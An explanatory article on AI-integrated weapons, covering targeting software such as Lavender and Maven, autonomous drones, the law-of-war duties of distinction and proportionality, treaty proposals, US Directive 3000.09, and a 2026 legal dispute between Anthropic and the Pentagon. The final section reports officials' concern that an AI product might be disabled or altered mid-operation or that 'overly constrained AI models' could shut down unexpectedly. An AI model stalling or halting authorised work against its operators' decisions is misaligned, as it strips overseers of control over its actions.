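# AI-integrated weapons: proportionality, proliferation and whether an arms race can be avoided

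## What AI-integrated weapons are and what the dispute is about

An AI-integrated weapon is any weapon or targeting process in which artificial intelligence (AI) finds, selects, recommends or engages targets. The term covers a program that ranks suspected fighters for an intelligence officer as well as a drone that steers itself into a tank after its radio link fails. Armed forces already use both. In Ukraine, Russian and Ukrainian units fly attack drones that can finish a strike without contact with an operator, according to Vision of Humanity, a site of the Institute for Economics and Peace. In Gaza, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have used software that proposes people and buildings for attack. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) recounts that US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform, in the 2026 war against Iran to get information to commanders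 in minutes instead of hours or days.

Governments have discussed rules for such weapons for more than a decade, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. For most of that time they focused on weapons that choose their own targets. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) notes in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the discussion has widened since 2023, and that the wars in Gaza and Ukraine have drawn attention to software that supplies targets but leaves the firing to people. The dispute is over whether these weapons and software weaken the legal protection of civilians and make force easier to use, and whether rival powers can agree on limits before competition rules them out.

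### One strike, from sensor to impact

Suppose an army is searching for an enemy ammunition store outside a town. It starts with satellite images, drone video, radar tracks, intercepted calls and social media posts. Analysts used to go through such material themselves, but modern sensors now produce far more than they can read. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that sorts it. MetaConstellation, a platform from the US company Palantir, runs image-recognition models over the pictures to detect and track vehicles and structures, and other models over the text. The company Primer says in its marketing that one of its products picks Russian speech out of radio noise, translates it and condenses it into bullet points. In the search for the ammunition store, such software might mark a barn on a map because trucks visit it every night.

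A person or a system then has to put the barn on a target list. The IDF's Gospel system proposes buildings, bridges, tunnels and other structures as targets. Its Lavender system proposes people, scoring them on patterns of phone calls, social-media connections and frequent changes of address. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from journalists who interviewed Israeli intelligence staff. The output at this stage is a suggestion to destroy something or kill someone, rather than a summary of what the sensors picked up.

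Next, an officer, often with a legal adviser, decides whether to approve the strike by asking whether the barn really is a military target and how many civilians a strike would hurt. Armed forces call predicting this civilian harm collateral damage estimation. An article in the law journal JUSTICE gives the Israeli account of this stage, in which the IDF uses AI only for early intelligence gathering and experts then corroborate and review the results. How reliable that review is depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Wood and colleagues point out that the way a system presents its recommendations can make people more likely to take them for granted, even when a human formally makes the whole decision.

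The planners also choose a weapon and a time. A smaller warhead may spare the neighbouring house, and attacking when that house is empty may spare its occupants. AI helps with these choices too, since Maven ranks courses of action as well as targets for the officer who decides.

The last stage is the flight to the target. Many guided weapons fly to the coordinates they receive, but some now have to recognise the target themselves, usually because the enemy jams radio signals. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones sells a "Last Mile module" that keeps a drone on its target after the radio link is lost. Outsiders can rarely tell how well such recognition works. The algorithm in the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, was trained on more than 800,000 image frames, which Wood and colleagues calculated would make a little over nine hours of film at cinema speed. The comparison is rough,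 as they partly concede, because engineers probably choose the frames with care. They still doubted that this was enough training for a weapon that will probably kill the people inside the vehicles it hits.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system, such as Lavender, Gospel or Maven, is software that gathers data and recommends targets or weapons to the people who make the decision. An autonomous weapon system, once a person has activated it, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. The user sets where and for how long it will operate, and it strikes when its sensors detect a match with a target profile, a general description such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian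 organisation that promotes the law of war, bases its analysis in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* on this uncertainty.

A weapon can meet this definition without AI. A landmine does, because the weight of a foot or a wheel sets it off after the soldier who laid it has left. The automatic guns that shoot down missiles approaching a warship can work the same way. The ICRC excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already picked, so a drone with a last-mile module counts as autonomous only if its software may select a target that the operator never chose.

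The distinction matters because the two technologies tend to fail in different ways. Wood and colleagues argue that the concerns about limited, last-mile autonomy are mostly about reliability, meaning whether the weapon recognises what its makers meant it to recognise. With decision support, much of the problem lies with the user, who may hand over to the software a judgement that the law assigns to people. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, observe that this software has had comparatively little scrutiny. That is odd, because it has already supplied targets in Gaza, among a dense civilian population. The autonomous weapons now in service mostly attack missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and under an operator who can intervene, although the ICRC sees those limits loosening.

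### The three legal duties

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Its main text on attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Most legal argument about AI weapons concerns three duties in the protocol.

Article 48 contains the duty of distinction. The parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A barn full of shells meets both conditions, but it probably no longer does a week after the enemy has emptied it.

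The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) bans any attack that may be expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Under the precautions in Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must also warn civilians unless circumstances rule that out, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

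By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the protocol, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. None of the three main parties to the 2026 Iran war has therefore accepted it as a treaty, but the rule of proportionality still binds them. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, find that the rule is customary law, which grows out of the settled practice of states, and that it applies in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

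Suppose a farmer is ploughing the field next to the ammunition store described earlier. A 2000 report to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, used almost this case and concluded that the farmer's presence alone should not rule out the strike. The commander has to weigh a probable death against shells that the enemy will no longer be able to fire, and there is no common unit for comparing them. The commander must make this judgment before the attack, based on what it is reasonable to expect at the time, so a strike can break the rule even if, by luck, it kills nobody. If a bus turns into the lane a second before impact, the deaths of its passengers do not make the decision unlawful in hindsight. But if the crew sees the bus in time to divert the missile and the expected harm has become excessive,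 Article 57 requires them to stop the attack.

The ICTY report listed questions that this leaves unresolved: what relative value to give military advantage and civilian harm, what to include in the sum, over what time and area to measure, and how much danger a commander must accept for his own troops to spare civilians. It said that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to agree on the values. Better sensors and software may improve the estimate of who is standing near the barn, but even a perfect estimate would not settle that disagreement.

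Proportionality in this sense does not limit the force an army may use against enemy soldiers. The Marine Corps Association's *Proportionality in the Law of War* gives the example of an enemy squad with no civilians or civilian property nearby. The commander may attack it with any combination of weapons without violating the principle, although other rules still apply. People often confuse proportionality with "proportionate response", which concerns the amount of force a state uses against its enemy. Whether a state may go to war at all is a separate matter, governed mostly by the UN Charter, which allows force in self-defence and for very few other purposes. The ICTY report deliberately kept the law on going to war separate from the rules on conduct, because rules that bound only the aggressor would be unlikely to reduce anyone's suffering. A state can therefore fight an illegal war with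 strikes that are each lawful under the rules on conduct. For the same reason, the three duties do not address one of the main fears about AI weapons, that they make fighting easier to start.

### Spread and rivalry

That fear, and the question of whether limits could hold, belong to the study of how states arm themselves, which has its own vocabulary.

Proliferation is the spread of a weapon or capability to more states and armed groups. AI weapons can spread as components or as complete systems. For example, the Russian V2U attack drone, which Vision of Humanity describes as identifying targets with no operator link, carries chips from the US company Nvidia.

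In an arms race, rivals build up arms rapidly, each in response to the other. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI describes one as already under way. Heavy spending alone would not prove this, since two states can both arm quickly for reasons that have little to do with each other.

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to be safer make its rival less safe. If a state automates its air defences because it fears drone swarms, its neighbour's missiles deter it less, and the neighbour has a reason to buy more.

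Verification and confidence-building measures come up throughout the debate as remedies. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines or advance notice of military exercises, make rivals less likely to misread each other but do not limit weapons.

### Where the dispute stands

States already agree on some points, at least on paper. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) records that the CCW's members have affirmed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. US policy requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force. There is still no agreement on what "appropriate" requires or whether a treaty should define it. In November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria,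 proposed starting negotiations on rules. The CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a text. The week ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to make it binding. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker language, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

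There are three competing positions. The ICRC, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and many governments want a binding treaty. The ICRC's version would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest. Others would field AI weapons under existing law, which already covers every weapon. They expect the technology to make strikes more accurate and improve compliance, a claim that Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* finds hard to reconcile with reports from Gaza. Supporters of managed competition would limit the most dangerous uses and handle the rest through narrower measures. They argue from a premise of the analyst Paul Scharre, quoted by Wood and colleagues, that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, so it is unclear what a ban on "military AI" would cover. Much of the disagreement is about facts. People dispute whether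 an officer who works from a machine's recommendation still weighs civilian harm or only confirms a number, and whether these systems have so far spared civilians or exposed more of them to attack. They also dispute whether cheap weapons that risk no soldiers' lives make leaders quicker to fight, whether anyone can still control who gets them, and whether rivals would keep to a limit on software that none of them can easily inspect.

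## The case for a binding treaty

Outside governments, the main advocates of a treaty are the ICRC, Human Rights Watch, and Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of civil society groups that Human Rights Watch co-founded. The last two rely heavily on arguments about human dignity. In its paper on autonomous weapons, first published in October 2025, the ICRC makes a narrower legal argument, which defence ministries will find harder to dismiss because it starts from duties that every armed force already has.

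### Judging every possible strike

The law of war places its duties on people, such as the planners whom Article 57 addresses. The ICRC infers from this that software may carry out technical tasks for a commander, but a person must judge whether the attack is lawful and answer for that judgement. It also objects to the common claim that an autonomous weapon "decides" to strike, because in its view a person made that decision by launching the weapon.

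Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know for certain what it will strike or when, whereas a soldier who fires a guided missile at a barn knows the target and roughly when the missile will arrive. It is therefore unclear when the person activating the autonomous weapon could assess whether the attack is legal. Lawyers disagree about when an attack by such a weapon begins, and about whether a weapon that strikes five times has carried out one attack or five. The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins when the weapon is activated. A later starting point would leave no one to make the legal assessment, since no person need be involved after activation. Similarly, under the CCW's rules on mines, several duties that normally apply to an attack apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine.

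When activating the weapon, the user must therefore make sure that any strike it might make would be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it, anywhere in its area and at any time while it runs. The user has to allow only for reasonably foreseeable changes. But the number of possible strikes grows with the area and the running time, and at some point nobody can be sure that all of them would be lawful. For this reason, the ICRC holds that a user can meet the duty only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

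The ICRC asks that the user have "a reasonable degree of certainty" about the weapon's effects but gives no error rate, so the standard remains vague. A commander might reply that artillery shells also miss and that the law tolerates some misses. The ICRC's argument is strongest when the user is unsure what the weapon will aim at, which is a different problem from a shell missing its target.

### The submarine and the truck

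The ICRC compares two weapons, one whose user could meet the duty and one whose user probably could not. The first reacts to a type of enemy military submarine, identified by its sonar return, shape and direction of travel. Lawyers call such a submarine a military objective by nature because it exists to fight, so its legal status is unlikely to change between the weapon's activation and the strike. A merchant ship is also unlikely to match the profile. The user could therefore meet the duty without knowing which submarine will come past, or when.

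The second weapon looks for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. These trucks are military objectives only because of how they are used. A truck that carries troops to the front in the morning may be an ordinary civilian vehicle again by the afternoon, and families fleeing the fighting may be driving trucks that look the same. A better camera would help only a little, because the weapon could recognise the model correctly every time and still hit the wrong truck. Whether a truck is a lawful target depends on who is using it and for what. The same difficulty arises with a hotel where troops are sleeping for a few nights. With a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, the user would also have to know what the enemy intends.

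Suppose a commander sends the second weapon to patrol a road for six hours. The commander has to judge in advance that every truck that might use the road in that time would be a lawful target. If civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to set the weapon off, the ICRC regards activating it as an indiscriminate attack. By the same logic, the commander would have broken the law even if the only truck to come along was full of soldiers. A weapon built to hit troop carriers, which are military by nature, also fails the test if its sensor cannot tell them from the civilian vehicles in the area.

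Proportionality raises a further problem, even for a weapon that never mistakes its target. A tank is a military objective wherever it stands, but attacking it beside a block of flats endangers far more civilians than attacking it in an empty field. The number of civilians nearby changes, and the value of destroying one more tank depends on the state of the battle at the time. A user who does not know when and where the weapon will strike cannot make a specific estimate of the expected civilian harm or of the military advantage it must be weighed against.

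Some states say commanders should judge military advantage over an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this only when the strikes are connected. If an air force sends loitering weapons, which circle until they find a target, against several radars to break an air-defence system, it may judge each strike in light of that aim. If the strikes are unconnected, the user must justify each one separately, and cannot use tanks destroyed in one place to justify killing a family in another.

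People are the hardest targets to judge in advance. The law protects soldiers who surrender and soldiers too badly wounded to fight, and a person can join either group within seconds. There is no single agreed way to surrender. Canada and the United States read a white flag as an offer to talk, while France and Belgium read it as surrender. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may look to a sensor much like one who is about to shoulder a weapon. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of violations. It adds that using large numbers of such weapons might also breach the separate ban on fighting in a way that leaves no survivors, if the weapons could not recognise surrender or injury.

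### What the treaty would contain

The ICRC wants two bans. One would cover unpredictable weapons, whose users cannot understand, predict and explain how they work and what they will do. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to firing blind. The clearest case is a weapon that goes on learning after activation. GIGA Focus (2026), a policy paper from a German research institute, distinguishes these weapons from systems whose training ends before deployment, which lawyers can at least in principle review. Read strictly, the ICRC's ban might also rule out most weapons that recognise targets with neural networks. The ICRC says the ban is likely to cover weapons that use machine learning, and it wants users to be able to explain a system's output, which is difficult because even engineers often struggle to explain why a network classified an image as it did. Much would depend on how negotiators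 defined a sufficient explanation.

The other ban covers anti-personnel systems. The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, from March 2024, offers draft wording that would prohibit any autonomous weapon triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The ban would cover developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring and using such weapons, and in a civil war it would bind armed groups too. A weapon triggered by a tank would stay lawful, although it would probably kill the crew.

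For all other autonomous weapons the ICRC proposes limits, each of which makes the advance judgement easier.

| Subject | What the ICRC proposes | How it helps the user |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Only objects that are military by nature | Whatever matches the profile is likely to remain a lawful target |
| Duration and area | Limits on running time and on where the weapon operates | Less can change between activation and strike |
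| Scale | A cap on the number of engagements | There are fewer attacks to judge in advance |
| Situation | Use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present | There is little civilian harm to weigh |
| Supervision | A person who can monitor the weapon and switch it off in time, as far as feasible | Someone can still cancel an attack that has become unlawful |

If supervision is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself. The limit on situations would probably restrict armies most. The ICRC's 2024 draft has a looser version of this limit. Its request that users avoid "concentrations of civilians" might allow a tank-hunting drone over farmland with a few scattered houses, which the later paper would not allow.

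Governments have already discussed many of the limits a treaty could contain. The draft text before the CCW's expert group in September 2026 listed limits on target type, duration, geographic area, scale and number of engagements, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It did not ban systems that target people. Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the draft anyway and to argue for that ban once negotiations began.

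Campaigners' case for banning autonomous weapons that target people rests partly on dignity. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) argues that a machine cannot recognise a human being as one, or understand what it means to end a life, so letting it choose whom to kill is an affront to dignity. Human Rights Watch (2024) quotes Christof Heyns, the UN expert on unlawful killings whose 2013 report helped start the debate, as writing that people become "zeros and ones" in the weapon's sights. If this is right, it would be wrong to use even a weapon that never confused a soldier with a civilian. It is less clear why the same reasoning would permit a weapon that targets tanks and kills their crews. Those soldiers also die because a sensor matched a pattern, and the only difference from infantry is that the pattern described their vehicle.

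Stop Killer Robots is also concerned about autonomous weapons outside war. It expects police forces to use them, and human rights law allows police to kill only as a last resort.

### Why the advocates want it early

Human Rights Watch (2012) wanted fully autonomous weapons banned before any entered an arsenal, warning that states would become harder to persuade as they invested in the technology. In *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Goose limited the ban to work on technology that could serve only such weapons, so that it would not stop military robotics in general.

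The ICRC similarly argues that military powers hesitate to give up a weapon they own before their likely enemies do, and it blames this hesitation for the survival of anti-personnel landmines. When states banned certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995, no army had fielded the weapons, so none had to disarm first. The ICRC also worries that if armies get used to sending autonomous weapons into towns, or against people, they may come to read the existing rules as allowing it, and that this change would be hard to reverse.

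The case for a treaty has had to adapt because autonomous weapons are already in use. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) acknowledges that armies now use them on the battlefield, for example in Ukraine. The early ban proposed by the ICRC therefore targets particular uses. Because armed forces have mostly kept these weapons away from civilians, many of its limits would formalize what careful forces already do. Those forces would give up fairly little by accepting the limits now. They will have to give up more if drones that pick out vehicles near the front become normal equipment, and this is probably already true in Ukraine.

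Stop Killer Robots thought one year of negotiations would be enough, but the November 2026 conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to start them. The campaign had also pointed to a way around the consensus rule. Under Article 8 of the CCW, any member can propose a new protocol, and if a majority agrees, a negotiating conference open to all states must follow. The campaign would go ahead without the states that refuse. That could produce a treaty fairly quickly, though the countries with the most advanced weapons might well stay outside it.

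### Three objections

Opponents of a treaty often say that the law already forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, whatever the weapon. Jurist's *Time Is Running Out to Stop Killer Robots* (2021) attributes this view to India, Russia, Israel and the United States. The ICRC partly agrees. It believes that the legal review Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires before a state adopts a new weapon should, if rigorous, already impose many of the limits it wants. But each state reviews its own weapons, and states differ on what the existing rules demand of autonomous ones. A treaty would give them a common standard. The Jurist article argues that the disagreement between states is itself a reason for new law. That is a fair reply, although the states that disagree would still have to sign the treaty.

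The objection also fits some of the proposed rules much better than others. A ban on weapons whose effects nobody can predict mostly restates the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) complained that the prohibitions in the CCW draft largely did the same, and asked for more specific ones. Other parts of the ICRC's proposal would be new. Existing law lets an army attack enemy soldiers with any lawful weapon, and lets it attack near civilians if the expected harm is not excessive. The ICRC would forbid the use of autonomous weapons against soldiers and confine the weapons to places without civilians. It argues that states have often banned weapons that the general rules allowed in some cases, after weighing their military usefulness against the harm they risked. Anyone who opposes these parts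 of the treaty has to explain why such uses should stay lawful, rather than just point out that the law already covers them.

A second worry is that any definition will soon be out of date. GIGA Focus, which supports a treaty, observes that autonomy is a matter of degree and that states have not agreed at what point it becomes unacceptable. A definition might therefore cover systems under real human control or miss the most dangerous ones. The ICRC tries to avoid this by basing its definition on what people do after activation, whatever technology the weapon uses. Human inputs that do not materially affect target selection or the strike do not count, so an army could not avoid the treaty by adding a button that has no real effect on either.

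A definition of this kind should outlast several generations of technology, but it is harder to apply to a weapon with more than one mode. Stop Killer Robots applies the term to any system set to work autonomously when someone uses it, so the same drone might fall under the treaty one day and outside it the next. Small changes in wording also matter. Human Rights Watch feared that the word "identify" in the CCW draft could narrow the definition. A government might claim, for instance, that its weapon only detects a heat pattern without identifying anything.

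The third objection is the most serious for anyone whose main concern is Gaza. The ICRC's paper leaves out decision-support systems, and the argument about possible strikes does not simply extend to them, because an officer who approves a target from Lavender knows whom the strike is meant to kill and can choose when. The campaigners therefore make a separate case about these systems. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states could guarantee, among other things, meaningful human control and a pace that users can mentally handle.

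Apart from automation bias, Human Rights Watch worries in its briefing that armies adopt these systems faster than anyone can test them, and that officers cannot check the information the systems give them. An officer may weigh civilian harm carefully and still misjudge it because the software's output contains errors that are not visible on the screen. Human Rights Watch also argues that an army that chooses a system which leaves only minutes to verify a target should not be able to use lack of time as an excuse for skipping checks. The ICRC reasons similarly that an attacker may have to use another feasible weapon instead of an autonomous one if the alternative would let someone intervene or warn civilians.

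These are good reasons for stricter rules on targeting software, but a moratorium would be much harder to obtain than the weapons treaty. The moratorium's scope is unclear, since an officer may consult a ranked list of targets without basing a decision on it. It would also require the United States and Israel to stop using software they have already relied on in war, and the campaigners say that states are hardest to persuade once they have invested in a technology.

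## The case for fielding AI weapons under existing law

Most opponents of a treaty judge a weapon by how many civilians it kills, and they think a machine could kill fewer than a frightened soldier would. They also think that existing law is enough, and that countries restricting their own weapons only help rivals that do not. If they are right, fielding these weapons quickly would do little harm to civilians, and delay seems reckless.

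### Machines that can afford to wait

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could fight more lawfully than people. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About one in ten soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them without need, and fewer than half agreed that all non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Arkin thought robots only had to behave better than this, not perfectly.

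Arkin's main point is that a robot does not have to defend itself as a soldier does. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car coming too fast has seconds to decide whether to fire, and waiting may be fatal. A robot can let the car come closer, because losing a robot costs only money. Arkin also expected robots to avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already believe. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Crew members reported a fighter descending towards them while the ship's own data showed the aircraft climbing.

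Arkin designed software, which he called an ethical governor, to sit between a robot's targeting system and its weapon. It withholds fire unless the robot's orders require the strike and no rule drawn from the law of war forbids it. It then compares weapons and firing positions to find the combination likely to do civilians the least harm. If none is acceptable, the robot does not shoot.

Later claims are more modest. A 2018 US government paper for the CCW on the humanitarian benefits of these technologies listed munitions that disable themselves, software that spots civilians, and better predictions of a strike's effects. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), by Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of the US research organisation CNA, examines where software might prevent a mistake, such as when someone walks into the target area after planners have counted the civilians there.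 A US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. An Air Force review found that video had shown a child at the site about two minutes before the launch. An automatic alert might have drawn attention to the child, whom the analysts missed.

Arkin's governor has to identify civilians. A programmer can easily write a rule against shooting them, but sensor data is often not enough to tell who they are, as with the ICRC's utility trucks. Arkin accepted that the technology was not ready and supported a moratorium until it was. Whether a robot waits before firing also depends on its user. An army can set a robot to hold fire, but it can equally buy one because it shoots faster than people can, and a small attack drone with a few minutes of battery left cannot wait for long.

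The most convincing examples, like the child in Kabul, involve software that warns a person who can still call off the strike. They are good reasons to use AI in targeting, but not to remove the operator. The case for removing the operator is stronger where jamming has cut the radio link and the alternative is an artillery barrage. None of this shows that armies using such software have harmed fewer civilians, and the reports from Gaza are discouraging.

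### Whether existing law is enough

Michael Schmitt, a US scholar of the law of war, answered Human Rights Watch's call for a ban in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). He distinguished the lawfulness of a weapon from the lawfulness of its use. A weapon is unlawful in itself only if nobody could ever aim it at a military objective, or if it causes needless suffering. An autonomous weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers may still be lawful in an empty desert or on the high seas, where there are no civilians. Using the same weapon in a city would be a crime under existing law.

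On proportionality, Schmitt observed that a machine could follow the set procedure for estimating collateral damage. Military advantage is harder to compute. He suggested that people could decide in advance how much civilian harm a given type of target would justify, set the figure cautiously, and change it as the battle changed. The ICRC's objection about the changing value of a tank applies here, since a figure set in the morning may be wrong by noon. Schmitt's method therefore works best on short missions with few civilians nearby, which are roughly the missions the ICRC would allow. The two sides differ mainly over whether commanders should be free to judge the remaining cases for themselves.

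Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, doubted in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013) that anyone could clearly define what a ban would forbid, because automation arrives in small steps. A drone first flies itself, then tracks a vehicle, then suggests a target, and eventually fires on its own when its operator would be too slow. They wanted the countries that lead in the technology to develop common standards gradually, starting with legal reviews of weapons, and to be fairly open about them.

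In such a review, government lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military objective when they use it as intended. Lawyers can answer most of these questions about a rifle from tests on a range, but a neural network's test results depend on how closely the test resembles the battlefield, and a software update can change them. The law requires no particular level of reliability, and governments don't have to publish their findings. Only a minority of states have said they conduct such reviews systematically. Anderson and Waxman's proposal therefore depends on governments being open about a procedure that most carry out in private, if at all.

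The US government has taken much the same position in Geneva. It has resisted the phrase "meaningful human control", arguing that the law requires attacks to be lawful but does not require a person to steer them. In its view, a weapon that corrects its own aim in the last seconds may carry out a commander's intention better than one under manual control. In 2023, the US and several allies proposed draft articles to the CCW that mostly spelled out what existing law implies for autonomous weapons.

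### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued its rules for these weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and updated them in January 2023. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) explains that every US weapon goes through testing and review, and the directive adds a review by senior officials. Under the 2023 text, a new weapon passes through five stages.

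1. Officials classify the weapon. If an operator picks each target or group of targets, it counts as semi-autonomous and skips the senior review. So do supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attack, and systems that use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment.
2. Before formal development of any other autonomous weapon, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the plan. The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area they intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. Lawyers make a preliminary review.
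3. Engineers test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after changes to the software.
4. Before the weapon enters service, senior officials decide a second time. They check the test results, the operators' training and the controls for switching the weapon off, and lawyers complete a full review.
5. In use, commanders and operators must follow the law of war and their rules of engagement.

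The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, if the military need is urgent. The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. When the 2023 version appeared, experts told Breaking Defense that it added no major new limits but turned a vague process into one that project managers could follow. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, a US research group, thought the purpose was partly to let those managers go ahead. Software such as Lavender falls outside the senior review because a person formally selects the target.

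On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. Its terms include a 90-day deadline, a yearly review, and personal accountability for commanders at every level (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego objected that such a short timetable left little room to study the risks to US troops, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In his letter, he also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff assigned to civilian harm (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The 2023 text remains the latest known version.

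A more basic weakness is that the directive is policy, so the department that wrote it can set it aside. In January, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive any requirement that is not in a statute. He named testing and certification among the possible obstacles. He did not mention Directive 3000.09, but nothing in the strategy protects it. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly has tried to put part of the matter into law by adding a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. If Congress enacts the provision, the board could not waive it.

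### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The question of who decides when AI is ready for war reached the courts in 2026, in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that came to allow foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

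Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He said he was describing the product's limitations, not questioning the military's judgment, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic also objected on principle, saying that dropping its restrictions on Claude's use would contradict its deeply held values.

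The Pentagon argued that the law and the elected government decide how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier should have no veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also warned that it might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Joel Thayer, a supporter of the Pentagon's position, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". The dispute was largely about who sets the limits, since the Pentagon has said, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, that it does not intend to use Claude for either forbidden purpose.

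On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Congress created that label for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Within hours OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

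Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. She found that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down Claude once the Pentagon has installed it, and noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably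 agree to do so. Unless the court reverses the ruling, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its supply chain under that second law.

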